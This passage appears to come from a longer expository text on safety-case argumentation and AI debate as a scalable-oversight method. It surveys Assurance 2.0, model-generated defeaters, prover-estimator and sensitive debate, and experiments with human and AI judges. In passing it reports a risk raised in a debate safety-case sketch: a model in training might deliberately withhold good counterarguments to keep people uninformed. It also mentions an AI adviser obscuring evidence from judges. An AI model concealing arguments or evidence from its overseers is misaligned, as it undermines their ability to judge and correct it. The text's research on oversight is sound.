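Assurance 2.0 requires *indefeasible* confidence in the top claim. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines this as confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Some doubts may remain if the engineers have identified them and are confident that they don't matter. Developers and reviewers can also use this criterion to decide when to stop looking for doubts.

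Each step must be deductive, meaning that the subclaims and side-claim together guarantee the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" that claim, the step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Bloomfield and colleagues say they don't use a nonmonotonic logic to settle disputes because such logics determine what to conclude from conflicting information. Someone certifying an aircraft wants to know which parts of the case are still in dispute, so that the engineers can resolve them first.

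This standard moves much of the uncertainty into side-claims and written justifications that people have to judge. It also requires a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody has for a model trained by machine learning. Nobody understands a river that well either, so an auditor will rarely be able to call a claim about dead fish indefeasible. The rule that an unresolved doubt blocks the decision is easier to adopt, and it makes sense when acting on a false claim would do much more harm than waiting.

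*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how a team looked for defeaters in a safety case for advanced AI. The team tested the argument for validity and soundness, reviewed defeaters inherited from an earlier case, held a brainstorming session, and noted more while drafting. One defeater they found is that two claims rely on the same indirect test, so the evidence for them is not independent. The team treats the defeaters that remain open as signs of where more evidence is needed.

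### Objections written by language models

Language models can help search for missing objections. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to find defeaters for claims about a drone's battery and about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The model fully matched more than half of the 123 defeaters that human analysts had already found, and missed fewer than 15%. It did worst on defeaters that question an unstated assumption, such as the assumption that the collider's system monitors the right signal. It also proposed five plausible dangers to the drone that the analysts had overlooked, including attacks by birds. The match rates measure only how many known defeaters the model found, so a model could score well by listing every conceivable objection. Some of GPT-3.5's suggestions were far-fetched.

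*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), later work from the University of Toronto, also measured how useful the suggestions were. Reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters, and eight practitioners used the tool to develop safety cases. The practitioners added about 32% of the suggestions to their cases, and only about 5% could not be fixed. About 23% of the defeaters in the user study came only from people and about 30% only from the model, which is a good reason to use both.

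Viger argues that a model's invented objections are a tolerable risk because they create false doubt rather than false confidence. That is reasonable when an engineer can discard bad suggestions, but not when a program sends every suggestion straight to a solver. In that case X, an invented objection, would overturn a sound report.

Someone therefore has to decide which suggestions to admit, and experts disagree about this. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examined how two reviewers had scored the Toronto defeaters on whether they specified what was wrong, where and why. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A classifier trained on the defeaters that the reviewers agreed about reached an average F1 score of 0.84, but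 it applies the same criteria, which don't test whether a defeater is true. For example, "The night manager raised the sensor's reading at 2 p.m. to discredit the factory" specifies what, where and why, but could be entirely made up.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes keeping a written record of each defeater instead. Each card gives the reasons for including or dismissing the defeater, the assumptions behind it and its potential impact. The card doesn't settle whether X is true, but a later reviewer can see from it that nobody had any evidence for X.

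### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using a second AI to look for objections. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI judges who is right. The debaters can narrow the dispute to one point, then to one part of that point, until they reach a question the judge can answer. A debate about the fish might begin with the cause of death and end with whether a serial number in the morning's calibration record matches the sensor in the river. The judge would check that one number without needing to understand the whole report.

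The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters can run into the *obfuscated-arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. But neither of them can factor the number, which Bob would need to do to find the false claim, so he loses if he has to point to it.

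*Prover-estimator debate* changes Bob's task:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and divides her argument for it into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides that subclaim further.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last small claim. Alice gains points when she has correctly identified the direction of Bob's error, and loses points when she has it wrong.

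If one of ten intervals contains a factor and nobody knows which, Bob can say that each is 90% likely to contain none. Alice can only guess which interval contains it, so she gains very little, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find good enough probabilities with computing power comparable to Alice's, as long as she uses few subclaims at a time.

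But Bob can also defeat a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims, so the protocol works only for arguments that are *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρε. Suppose Alice argues that most studies support a drug because two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion requires every one of n subclaims to be true, ρ is n, because a single error is enough to defeat it. A report with 20 steps that must all hold is therefore much less stable than a two-thirds majority of 99 studies. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in how the original paper defined stability.

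*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states her subclaims and whether each is true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors (ρ), and she loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues on that one.

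Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim. If most of the papers don't support it, at least 17 of her 66 are wrongly counted, so checking one of the 66 at random finds an error more than a quarter of the time. If she says only 50 papers support it, a single error would reverse the result, so ρ is 50 and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive. With ρ at 4 and three levels of subclaims, a single debate catches a false answer at least one time in 64. Running 293 debates would catch it with 99% probability, while checking everything could mean examining 99³ claims, nearly a million.

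The earlier guarantee held only on average, but the new one holds for every question, which an auditor of a single report needs. Bob also doesn't have to know which subclaims are false. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol whose only access to human judgement is through questions can do substantially better.

However, Bob's random picks test only what Alice included. If she left out 40 papers that disagree with her, he could check all of her 99 without finding anything wrong. The theory rules this out by assuming that true subclaims always lead to a true conclusion, and that people can easily verify that her division of the argument meets this condition. The side-claim in a safety case plays the same role. In a debate with looser rules, Bob could mention the 40 papers if he knew about them.

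### People and AI systems as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged between pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, one copy argued for a single statement, true or false, and answered the judge's questions.

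People's accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but barely changed after a consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may have come from people who lost a false belief and then guessed.

The weaker AI judges gave mixed results. The table covers the versions without planted beliefs.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change? |
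|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

The experiment shows that people learned something from the debates and that most of these models did not. It doesn't show that people are the better judges. Most of the models were still right far more often than people after the debate, because they already knew much of the subject. Newer models may behave differently.

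Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a false belief, to see how they would handle it. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained most, but when it started with a false belief, it was still right only 20% of the time after the debate.

Several judges can do better than one if they vote separately. When people's votes were weighted by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, and discussion after the debate did not raise it further. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to discuss until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. An auditor who wants a second opinion from AI should therefore collect separate answers, preferably from different models.

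### What each method assumes

| | Safety case | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Objector | wants to find flaws, and has the time and expertise | about as capable as the other debater, and uses its best objections |
| Judge | understands the system and the whole case | reliable on the small questions that end a debate |
| New evidence | people can order tests and inspections | usually only what the debaters already know |

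*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods by using a safety case to list what debate would have to achieve. One risk it raises is that a model in training might never use certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out, according to the paper. The paper also restricts its argument to settings where a few errors do little harm.

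Consultancy, in which a person questions a single AI adviser, is closer to how people use AI reports today. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the human judges' mistakes in an earlier consultancy experiment to the adviser obscuring relevant evidence. A second AI with access to the same files can point out that evidence. For cases where the judge is much weaker than the debaters, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests that the debaters work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point the judge can check.

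Debate's main weakness for claims about the world is limited access to evidence. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from having learned facts that people haven't. A judge can't confirm such a fact by following the argument more carefully. Two copies of one model will also tend to lack the same facts, and neither can cite what a witness saw if nobody has interviewed her. Engineers working on a safety case can gather new evidence, for example by sending someone to a river, but only if they think of it.

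### Combining debate with a formal semantics

Researchers have linked debate to formal argumentation, but apparently nobody has tested this kind of debate with one of Dung's semantics deciding the outcome. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) presents Dung's frameworks and ASPIC+ as background for studying how language models debate. The closest work is *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026). In its system, CHAL, each AI keeps a graph of its claims and evidence, attacks are of the types ASPIC+ defines, and no claim can be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on.

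In CHAL, an AI adjudicator rules on the exchanges. The strength of each debater's overall position is the average strength of its claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims. One claim of strength 0.8 gives 0.4, and four such claims give 0.64, even if all four repeat the same sensor reading. CHAL also shows the debaters how much another claim would strengthen their position.

With a grounded extension, repeating an argument would not give it this advantage. The extension would also show which objections nobody had answered, regardless of the transcript's length or who spoke last, and the auditor could recompute it when new evidence arrived. The judge could then rule on particular premises, such as whether the calibration record is genuine, and use the solver to compute the overall verdict.

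The debaters could still enter baseless objections. To prevent these from affecting the result, the auditor could add an objection to the graph as an attack only when it comes with evidence that somebody can check, and keep doubts without such evidence on a separate list, with a person responsible for each. X would stay on that list until someone had examined the sensor for signs of tampering. If the decision were dangerous or hard to reverse, the auditor could follow Assurance 2.0 and wait for the result of that examination before accepting A.
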